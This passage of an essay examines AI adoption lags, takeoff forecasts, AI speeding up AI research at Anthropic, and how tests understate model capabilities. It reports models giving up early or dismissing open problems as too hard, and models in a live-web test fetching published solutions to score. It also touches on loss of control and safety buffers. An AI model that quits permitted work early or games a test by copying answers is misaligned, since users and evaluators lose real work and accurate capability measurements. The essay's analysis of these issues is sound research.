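Narayanan is sceptical about AI workers that slot into existing jobs, and compares them with electric motors, which made little difference until owners reorganised their factories. He also notes that the number of radiologists has grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would be nearly extinct within five years. This growth is good evidence against rapid replacement but not for slow adoption, because Narayanan says radiologists are taking up AI enthusiastically.

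Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares AI with a skilled immigrant. A capable, enterprising immigrant joins the economy in years, months or even weeks, he argues, looking for opportunities without waiting for an employer to redesign the office. People who think of AI as a new technology, he says, expect it to take decades. In 2024 Byrnes thought AI could not yet seek out opportunities in this way and would need a new kind of learning algorithm first.

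How soon real immigrants can start work in their field depends on who has to approve them. A foreign programmer with a work permit can start right away. A foreign doctor who moves to the United States usually has to pass more exams and repeat years of hospital training, however good she is. AI as capable as Byrnes imagines could spread through programming in months, but regulators could still take years to let it practise medicine.

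### New firms, rival states and falling prices

AI can spread even if old firms don't adopt it, provided new firms that use it can take their customers. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers, reports that law firms built around AI tend to start with a narrow range of fairly simple services. New firms often enter markets this way, but it takes time. If they begin with 1% of sales and the ratio of their sales to the old firms' grows by 20% a year, they will need about 25 years to reach half the market. If the ratio doubles every year, they will need about seven.

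New firms also need permission to compete. Curl and colleagues report that most American states limit who can share in legal fees, which keeps outside investors from owning law firms. These rules make it harder to finance a large company that offers cheap, standardised legal help.

Rivalry between countries pushes governments to promote AI. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries benefit from a general-purpose technology when it spreads across the economy, and that innovation alone is not enough. A government that agrees has a reason to push hospitals and schools to use AI as well as to support the companies that build it. But rivalry is a strong force only where falling behind is dangerous and easy to see. The Ottoman sultans adopted guns much faster than printing. Slow family courts won't make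 a modern country lose a war, so rivalry gives its government little reason to speed them up with AI.

Computer security is probably the area where even slow institutions will have to hurry. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A hospital may decide against using AI in patient care, but criminals who use AI can still attack its network.

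Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

A lower price helps only to the extent that price was the obstacle. In the office where checking cost $80 a task, the model cost $1. A free model would lower the average cost from $111 to $110, still more than the $100 it costs to do the task by hand. Cheap models help more if people can use them for checking, for example by running each task ten times and reviewing only those where the answers differ. They also weaken the people who control budgets. A nurse doesn't need a manager's approval to try a free tool, although she may still need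 approval to enter patient records.

### Two cases from medicine

Medicine has most of these obstacles at once, so it is a good place to see which ones matter. A randomised trial in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026.

For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in much of Europe. For the other half, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

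Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, and raised no more false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous, so the number of lives saved would be smaller than the number of extra cancers caught. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to show that AI was no worse. In interim results, AI had also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

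The trial began recruiting in April 2021, so the full results took almost five years. A better model would not have made the trial much shorter, because the researchers had to wait two years after each screening to count the cancers that appeared. The software aged in the meantime, and if regulators demand a new trial for every major version, hospitals will always be using AI from several years ago.

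The health authorities that run screening can refuse to use AI, but they pay the radiologists, so delay means higher spending as well as more missed cancers. Radiologists could object too, though they would mostly lose second readings of normal images. Both groups therefore have good reasons to accept AI in countries like Sweden. The incentive is weaker in the United States, where normally only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

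Utah has taken a different approach with prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. It lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin. Supervision loosens in stages:

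1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

The state is in effect reducing the work of checking as evidence builds up. But even if none of the 500 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 0.6% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of patients). That may be acceptable for creams but not for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, doctors would have to follow about 30,000 patients without seeing a single case of serious harm. The same method would therefore take much longer for dangerous drugs, even if every official wanted to move fast.

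Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Officials in other states can ignore both experiments and would lose little, but good results would make it harder for them to argue that the idea is unsafe.

### Where competition does not reach

A private firm that ignores a useful tool may go bankrupt, but many institutions face no such threat.

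| Institution | Who can refuse AI | What delay costs them | What users can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Judges and lawmakers | Longer queues, but no lost customers | Settle, or pay for private arbitration |
| State schools | Teachers and school boards | Little, unless many parents leave | Use a chatbot or a tutor at home |
| Universities | Departments and faculty committees | Little, as long as employers want degrees | Study alone, without getting a degree |
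| Government offices | Ministers, managers and unions | Perhaps some votes | Usually nothing |
| Regulated monopolies | Managers and the regulator | Little, if savings must go to customers | Usually nothing |

An unregulated monopoly has a good reason to cut costs with AI because it keeps whatever it saves, so monopoly alone doesn't make an institution slow to adopt AI. The incentive disappears when a regulator makes the firm pass on all its savings to customers, or when a government office that spends less gets a smaller budget the next year.

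Universities can be especially patient. Munger (2026), in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, mentions that Harvard has a 50-year plan for one of its campuses, and cites research arguing that universities have survived for almost a thousand years by reinventing themselves. But many decisions within a university are made separately by its different parts. Blekhman (2026), in *Universities are failing this AI moment*, found that some biology labs at the University of Chicago use AI for essentially everything, while others ban it. A university's labs can therefore include some of the heaviest users of AI while its exams stay the same for years.

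Courts can delay using AI, but other people's use of it will still affect them. If AI makes it cheap to sue, courts will receive more cases. Curl and colleagues expect judges either to take longer or to delegate more to assistants. Either would increase the pressure to let AI do some of the work, although many people will still want a human to decide their case.

### One sector or the whole economy

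A useful capability is likely to go unused for decades in a sector where these conditions hold together:

- Someone has the power to stop new organisations from using AI, as well as existing ones.
- Those with this power lose little by waiting, or gain from it.
- Customers can't easily go to another provider, another country or a chatbot at home.
- The benefits are hard to demonstrate, or the people who would receive them have little influence.

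Legal help for poor defendants meets most of these conditions, although private use of chatbots weakens the third. Swedish breast screening doesn't meet them, because the authorities gain from AI and now have strong evidence that it works. Software meets almost none of them.

Blocking AI across the whole economy seems much harder. Many industries have no licensing board, and a ban in one country would give firms in other countries an advantage. Governments would have to agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it against people who could run a model on their own computers.

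A few blocked sectors could still matter a great deal. In the example of goods and care, the share of workers in care, the blocked sector, grew from half to four-fifths. Care also became four times as expensive relative to goods, which gives patients and taxpayers a stronger reason to demand change. But they may not get it soon, since American healthcare prices and university fees have risen faster than most other prices for decades, and voters have not forced either sector to become cheap.

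An economy-wide gap could still last without anyone blocking AI, if models keep improving before people catch up with them.

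## What slow adoption does to takeoff forecasts

If models improve faster than people can adopt them, a forecast that AI will take off by some date can be right about the models and wrong about the economy. Forecasts often merge three takeoffs that could happen years apart:

- In the capability takeoff, AI goes from being able to do a modest share of work to being able to do nearly all of it.
- In the research takeoff, AI speeds up the development of AI, so progress itself gets faster.
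- In the economic takeoff, output grows far faster than its usual 2 or 3% a year.

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected full automation to come 69 years after machines that outperform people. In effect, they expected the economic takeoff to end 69 years after the capability takeoff. The research takeoff could come before either, because AI might speed up AI research before it can do most other jobs.

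### Constant lags and shrinking lags

Suppose AI can do 20% of all tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2034, but every system takes ten years to come into full use. AI then does 20% of the economy's tasks in 2040 and all of them in 2044. The ten-year delay gives people longer to prepare, but the economic takeoff still lasts four years.

In general, a system that appears in year *s* and has an adoption lag of *L* is in full use in year *s* + *L*. The time between the full use of an early system and a later one is therefore

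(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (*L*₂ − *L*₁).

If the lag falls from ten years to eight between 2030 and 2034, the economy reaches 20% in 2040 and 100% in 2042, so the economic takeoff is twice as steep as the capability takeoff. If the lag grows, the economic takeoff is flatter than the capability takeoff. The lag could easily grow, since the last tasks to be automated may be in hospitals and courts. With a lag of 25 years for the systems of 2034, the economy would not reach 100% until 2059. Cowen's slow takeoff needs a growing lag like this, or at least very different lags in different sectors, because a long lag that is the same everywhere would not produce it.

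Adoption lags have historically shrunk much too slowly to steepen takeoff. They have halved about every 62 years, so a ten-year lag would shrink by only about five months over four years. For lags to fall sharply, AI would have to do the work of adoption.

### Systems that overtake their predecessors

The lag could even shrink so fast that a later system comes into full use before an earlier one. Suppose AI assistants that can do 20% of tasks appear in year 0, and companies need ten years to reorganise around them. In year 4, AI workers appear that can do every task, and they take only two years to adopt because they integrate themselves. The AI workers are in full use by year 6, four years before the assistants would have been.

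The table assumes that each system spreads at a steady rate.

| Year | Tasks AI can do | Tasks AI does, with assistants only | Tasks AI does, with assistants and AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% | About 55% |
| 6 | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 100% |

An economist with only the usage figures would see AI's share of tasks rise by two percentage points a year until year 4, and would reasonably forecast 12% for year 6.

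In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected companies to need a lot of tedious work to get much out of intermediate models, whereas a later "drop-in remote worker" would join a company much as a new employee does. He argued that the economic value of AI could jump if the remote worker arrived before companies had finished integrating the intermediate models.

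Anthropic's engineers are a small example of such a jump. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code each engineer contributed per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, although staff had chatbots that could write snippets to copy. It began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer without help. Claude's share of the company's new code went from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But few employers could switch as easily as an AI company full of programmers.

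Whether the leap happens elsewhere depends on why the assistants took ten years. The AI workers appear four years later, so they come into use before the assistants only if their lag is under six years. If engineering and retraining took eight of the ten years, capable AI might do most of that work, and the leap would happen. If getting permission from regulators and unions took seven of the ten years, the AI workers would need at least seven years too, and would come into use after the assistants. Aschenbrenner's jump should therefore happen in software or marketing well before medicine, and the jump in total output would be smaller than the table suggests.

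Expecting a leap can also make it more likely. A manager who thinks next year's model will be able to integrate itself has good reason not to spend money integrating this year's. If many managers think this way, intermediate models will look even less useful in the economic data than they are.

### Adoption in Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson built the best-known early model of takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years. In the model, investment increases computing power and improves algorithms, which raises the share of tasks AI can do, and automating those tasks speeds up further progress.

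Davidson's forecast accounts for adoption mostly through the word "readily". A task counts as readily automatable when automating it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made this a priority. The milestones therefore allow for some engineering and reorganisation, but not for reluctance. A hospital that could switch in a year but chooses to wait twenty does not change the three-year figure, which is a forecast of the capability takeoff. Anyone who quotes it as a forecast of economic growth is adding an assumption about adoption lags.

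Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole economy in three parts. The first turns investment into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns effective compute into the share of tasks AI can automate and the number of digital workers to do them. The third calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

GATE's main friction is the cost of adjusting capital. Building chips, data centres and other equipment very fast costs more, so the economy spreads the work over more years. Users can raise these costs to slow automation. Because output funds further investment, slower automation also slows the growth of capability, which a simple lag would not do.

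In GATE, a single planner makes all the decisions, choosing investment to give people the most consumption over time. Such a planner would never leave a worthwhile capability idle because a faculty committee opposed it. The model can represent a chip shortage well but can hardly represent a licensing board, so it is better read as an estimate of how fast an economy could change if its institutions were willing. It also makes extreme assumptions about displaced workers, who either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good.

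### Korinek and Jones's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, give adoption a number of its own. Their model of the American economy up to 2030 uses three quantities:

- *m*, the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects;
- *d*, the diffusion share, which is how often people actually use AI when one of those tasks comes up;
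- *a*, the productivity gain each time they do, in logarithms.

Labour earns about 60% of income, so AI raises the economy's total factor productivity by roughly

0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*.

For example, in the middle scenario AI affects 30% of tasks by 2030, people use it 40% of the time, and the gain is 0.45. Multiplying these three numbers together and then by 0.6 gives about 3%. GDP rises by more than this because AI makes capital more useful and investors supply more of it.

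| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The formula uses only the product of capability and diffusion, so halving adoption has the same effect as halving the share of tasks AI can help with. If capability matches the extreme scenario but adoption matches the modest one, the formula gives a productivity gain of about 5%, compared with 14% at extreme diffusion. An economist couldn't tell from output alone whether the models or the institutions had limited the gain.

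All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with a diffusion share of 10%. Korinek and colleagues based this loosely on the Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms use AI. They lowered the figure because those firms use AI for few tasks and only some of the time. The values for 2030 are assumptions, which they chose to allow for both the quick uptake of language models and the slow spread of earlier technologies.

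In the model, AI adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If each scenario's curve continued past 2030, people would use AI for 90% of the tasks it affects by about 2032 in the extreme scenario and 2045 in the modest one. The paper stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out robots.

The starting value for *m* is a weakness. Korinek and colleagues set it at 14%, based on the share of working time that goes to tasks people already do with Claude, which measures use rather than capability. A task that AI could do well but that nobody gives it counts as one that AI doesn't affect, so the model understates current capability and misses part of today's overhang.

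The model also leaves little room for a research takeoff. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Research budgets grow with GDP, but physical tasks still slow research, new ideas become harder to find, and extra research takes decades to have its full effect. Korinek and colleagues say their estimates of AI's effect on the stock of ideas are probably too low. The model includes gains from AI improving AI only if the user enters a higher value of *a*.

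### AI companies as their own customers

A company that uses its models to build better models doesn't have to wait for hospitals or schools to adopt AI. It needs no licence, its staff know the tools, and they can start using a model before the public has it. If AI research takes off this way, wide adoption will hardly affect how fast capability grows, at least for a while.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

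Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. A model can write long-winded code, and people ask for things they would never have bothered to write by hand. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with the best Claude model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

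Writing code is also only part of research. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and even human colleagues find it hard to judge who "led" a project, so the rapid increase is more informative than the exact percentage.

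Experiments give a better idea of what Claude can do in research. In one, Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Using about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

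Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a better next step. Another Claude model, which knew how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

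### How much faster research has become

Staff from METR, an outside organization, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data to examine whether all this makes the models improve faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR measured progress with a combined index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

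METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check either judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

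The main counter-argument is that research needs more than researchers. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and faster coding doesn't supply it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI made researchers ten times as productive but they had no more computing power, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. To double the pace through labour alone, AI would have to make them about 3.5 times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed in April 2026 that doubling the pace would take a fivefold speed-up in labour.

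Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them. If researcher productivity and computing power both double, progress doubles, but AI alone would have made it only 46% faster, so less than half of the acceleration is directly due to AI. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how much research compute Anthropic added. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole acceleration, directly or indirectly, though a shortage of chips could still stop it.

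People are another bottleneck. Anthropic expects human review to hold back AI development if staff can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, and Wilmers and colleagues found that employees' attention was already scarce at Anthropic. In Epoch's tests, models also struggled to pick out the main findings of research, which more code would not fix. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again, and that this is the work Claude does best.

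So far the bottlenecks do not seem to have stopped the acceleration. METR saw none that would prevent it from continuing over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems designing and building their own successors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR employee Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress is thin evidence of compounding, and a one-off doubling of the pace would matter a lot but would not produce an explosion.

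Even a one-off doubling of the rate of AI progress would widen the overhang. In the simple adoption model, the overhang settles at the rate of progress divided by the rate of adoption, so it would eventually double even if schools and hospitals adopted AI as fast as before. Faster progress would also make leaps more likely. In the earlier example, the AI workers would appear in year 2, when companies were using the assistants for only 4% of tasks, instead of in year 4.

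AI companies still depend on outside customers for money, which helps pay for the computing power that research needs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But the speed-up came largely from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and Todd leaves open whether the company can keep that up. Investors can pay for chips long before customers do, so it might be years before slow adoption restrains research. If investors lost patience, research could slow quite suddenly.

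### Economic growth as a warning sign

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would give ample warning of the faster growth to come. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to transform the economy.

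Christiano's argument depends on people using the slightly worse AI that comes first. Suppose that if everyone adopted each new system immediately, output would double between 2030 and 2034, and again by 2035. With a one-year lag, the four-year doubling would start in 2031, three years before the fastest year of capability growth began. With a five-year lag, it would start in 2035, after that fastest year had ended. Christiano's prediction would still come true, since output would double over four years and then in one, but the four-year doubling would start too late to warn anyone about what the models could do.

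If the lag shrinks as well, the prediction itself could fail. In the leapfrog example, AI goes from doing 8% of tasks to doing all of them in two years, so there might be no slow doubling first. If the fastest change happens inside AI companies, growth need not come first. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that people could lose control of events before AI had much effect on GDP.

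Christiano's case is strongest where adoption is quick. Software firms have adopted coding agents within about two years. AI companies' revenue grew several-fold a year while most executives saw no effect on their firms' productivity. Someone who watches adoption and revenue gets an earlier warning than someone who watches GDP. Revenue is also an imperfect signal, because it includes money firms spend on tools they barely use.

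GDP is likely to be uninformative about takeoff for a while. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. They point out that AI's small effects on jobs so far fit both a modest scenario and the very beginning of an extreme one. Even in their extreme scenario, American output would take about four and a half years to double at its 2030 growth rate, so Christiano's four-year doubling would still not have started.

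Measurements inside AI companies would show a research takeoff sooner. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that public knowledge depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic now proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

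A warning is also more useful if people have agreed beforehand what counts as one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which Cotra summarises as progress that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and plausibly caused by AI. The company said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

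## Capabilities that nobody has drawn out of a model

Estimates of the overhang and warning thresholds for takeoff both depend on tests of what models can do. A test score is a lower bound on capability. A model that passes a fair test can do the task, but one that fails with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget might have passed with a better set-up.

A model that memorised the answers in training, or found them online, can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, and lucky guesses can also raise a score. Once testers have ruled these out, most of the remaining errors make the model look weaker than it is, so the real overhang may be larger than the measured one.

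### One added sentence

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding one sentence got much better arithmetic out of an existing model. The model was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions. The researchers asked it questions in the ordinary way, then asked again with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers gave this back to it in a second prompt that asked for the final answer.

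| Test | Ordinary prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder arithmetic word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The sentence helped most with problems that take several steps, and slightly lowered the score on questions about everyday knowledge. It probably helped because a language model writes its answer a little at a time and can build on what it has already written. If it has to answer at once, it can't write down its intermediate results.

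Kojima and colleagues ran their main experiments in April and May 2022, about two years after GPT-3 came out. The ability may not have been hidden for that long, because text-davinci-002 was newer than the original GPT-3. Researchers already knew that models reasoned better after seeing worked examples. With eight such examples, text-davinci-002 reached 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, so its scores with the added sentence still understated what the model could do.

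### Measuring the gains in training compute

There are five main ways to raise a model's score without building a new model:

- Prompting changes the text that the model receives.
- Tools let it use things like a calculator or a web browser.
- Scaffolding is software that lets a model act in steps, for example by assigning parts of a job to copies of itself and saving notes.
- Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data than the original training used.
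- More computing time lets a model reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best.

These methods help with different tasks, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing *C* scores 40% on a test, and a better prompt raises this to 60%. If a model without the better prompt would need training compute *C*′ to reach 60%, then

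compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the prompt helped as much, on that test, as training with five times the computing power would have.

For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much compute. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to using more than 20 times as much training compute. Most of the figures Davidson and colleagues give are also minimums.

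| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question | About 0.1% | The same |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
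| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | The same |

Davidson and colleagues took these numbers from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single one. The gains are often narrow, as in the last row, whereas more training compute tends to help with almost everything. Multiplying the rows together would be a mistake, because nobody knows how well the methods combine. Today's reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so Kojima's sentence would probably add little to their scores.

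These methods may not all reveal an ability that the model already had. Kojima's sentence contained no arithmetic, so the model must have learned its arithmetic earlier, but a search engine supplies facts that the model may never have seen. Fine-tuning could reveal an ability or add one, though if it uses only 0.1% as much computing as the original training, the model had probably already learned most of what it needed. The distinction may matter little to a safety tester, since a criminal can use a search engine too.

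### Models that give up early

In the GPT-5-era forum debate, a sceptic asked for a concrete task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation. Mathematics now provides some examples. It suits such tests because models can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, gave seven AI models 40 problems that were open at the start of 2026 but that people or AI systems had since solved. Each model had three hours per problem and no internet access. In the first run, the OpenAI and Anthropic models ended most attempts within minutes. So the researchers ran the test again, this time resuming the session whenever a model stopped without a valid proof and telling it how much time was left. GPT-6.1-sol went from two solved problems to seven, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from none to four, and GPT-6-luna from none to two.

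Each model tried each problem only once under each set of rules, so some of this could be chance. Another model, GLM-5.3, dropped from two solved problems to none. GPT-6.1-sol may also have benefited from what OpenAI's earlier models had found. When Yao and colleagues left out problems that OpenAI's models had solved first, or that someone had solved before GPT-6.1-sol's training data ended, GPT-6.1-sol's score rose only from two to four out of 15. Persistence helped mostly with the easier problems. Most of Claude Sonnet's resumed attempts stalled, and the model kept repeating that it could make no progress.

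The same experiment included an unfair test, in which the models had access to the live web. GPT-6.1-sol solved 27 of the 40 problems, but in 167 of the 181 successes across all models, the model had first fetched a published solution.

More money also helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult for a benchmark. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report that an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them with a budget of $300 per problem. With repeated attempts, some on larger budgets, it solved five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the benchmark run alone, and produced two and a half times as many solutions.

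One of the three extra solutions came from the benchmark run itself. A pricing error let the model exceed the $300 limit, and it disproved the conjecture for $405. This still counts as a failure on the benchmark, even though the model was capable of it.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the other conjectures in only one of three attempts each. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence that the problem is beyond the model. But three attempts should be enough to solve about 70% of such problems. Astra solved two, so there is probably only about one more among the conjectures still unsolved.

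### Use as a search for abilities

Testers can't try everything, so ordinary use is also a search for abilities. Suppose one relevant conversation in a million happens to set a model up in a way that reveals a certain skill. After *n* such conversations, the chance that somebody has seen it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*.

If each relevant conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a capability, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 10% after 100,000 such conversations and over 99% after five million. Conversations about unrelated tasks don't count towards these totals. If land registries don't use AI, nobody may find out whether a model can spot a forged deed, however many people use it to polish their emails.

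Underuse and ignorance can therefore reinforce each other. A registrar who has never heard of AI catching a forgery has little reason to buy it, and if registrars don't use it, nobody learns whether it can detect forgeries.

A discovery also helps other people only if they hear about it. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released the prompts for only ten.

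Underuse also leaves evaluators with fewer observations from users to build on. Mathematicians had found in ordinary use that models try to avoid open problems by pointing out that people have failed to solve them. When GPT-5.6 Sol proved a famous conjecture in July 2026, OpenAI's prompt told it not to dismiss the problem for this reason, according to *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026). An evaluator who didn't know about this habit might have concluded that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

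Davidson and colleagues suggest that safety tests include a "safety buffer" for abilities that nobody has found yet. Suppose models become dangerous at the level that 100 units of training compute would normally produce, and better elicitation after release could improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. The developer should then add protections once a model reaches the 10-unit level. The buffer has to cover what outsiders might do, because elicitation is cheap. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so fine-tuning it would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000.

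But it may not take millions of users to find the capabilities that matter. Kojima's result came from a handful of researchers, months before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) explains that the company tries its models on open problems during development. It found a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture this way, using a model that the public did not yet have. Outsiders who use a model intensively can also find a lot quickly. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) describes one such project, LuminaBench.

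This reply is convincing for mathematics, where testers have long lists of problems that people care about and a computer can check the answers. No such list exists for running a hospital ward, and a tester at an AI company would struggle to recognise a good solution. Developers and governments deliberately look for dangerous abilities, so the discovery of those is less likely to depend on chance than the discovery of an ability to schedule nurses. Even in arithmetic, where checking is easy, it took about two years from the release of GPT-3 for researchers to show how much one short sentence in a prompt could improve a model's answers.

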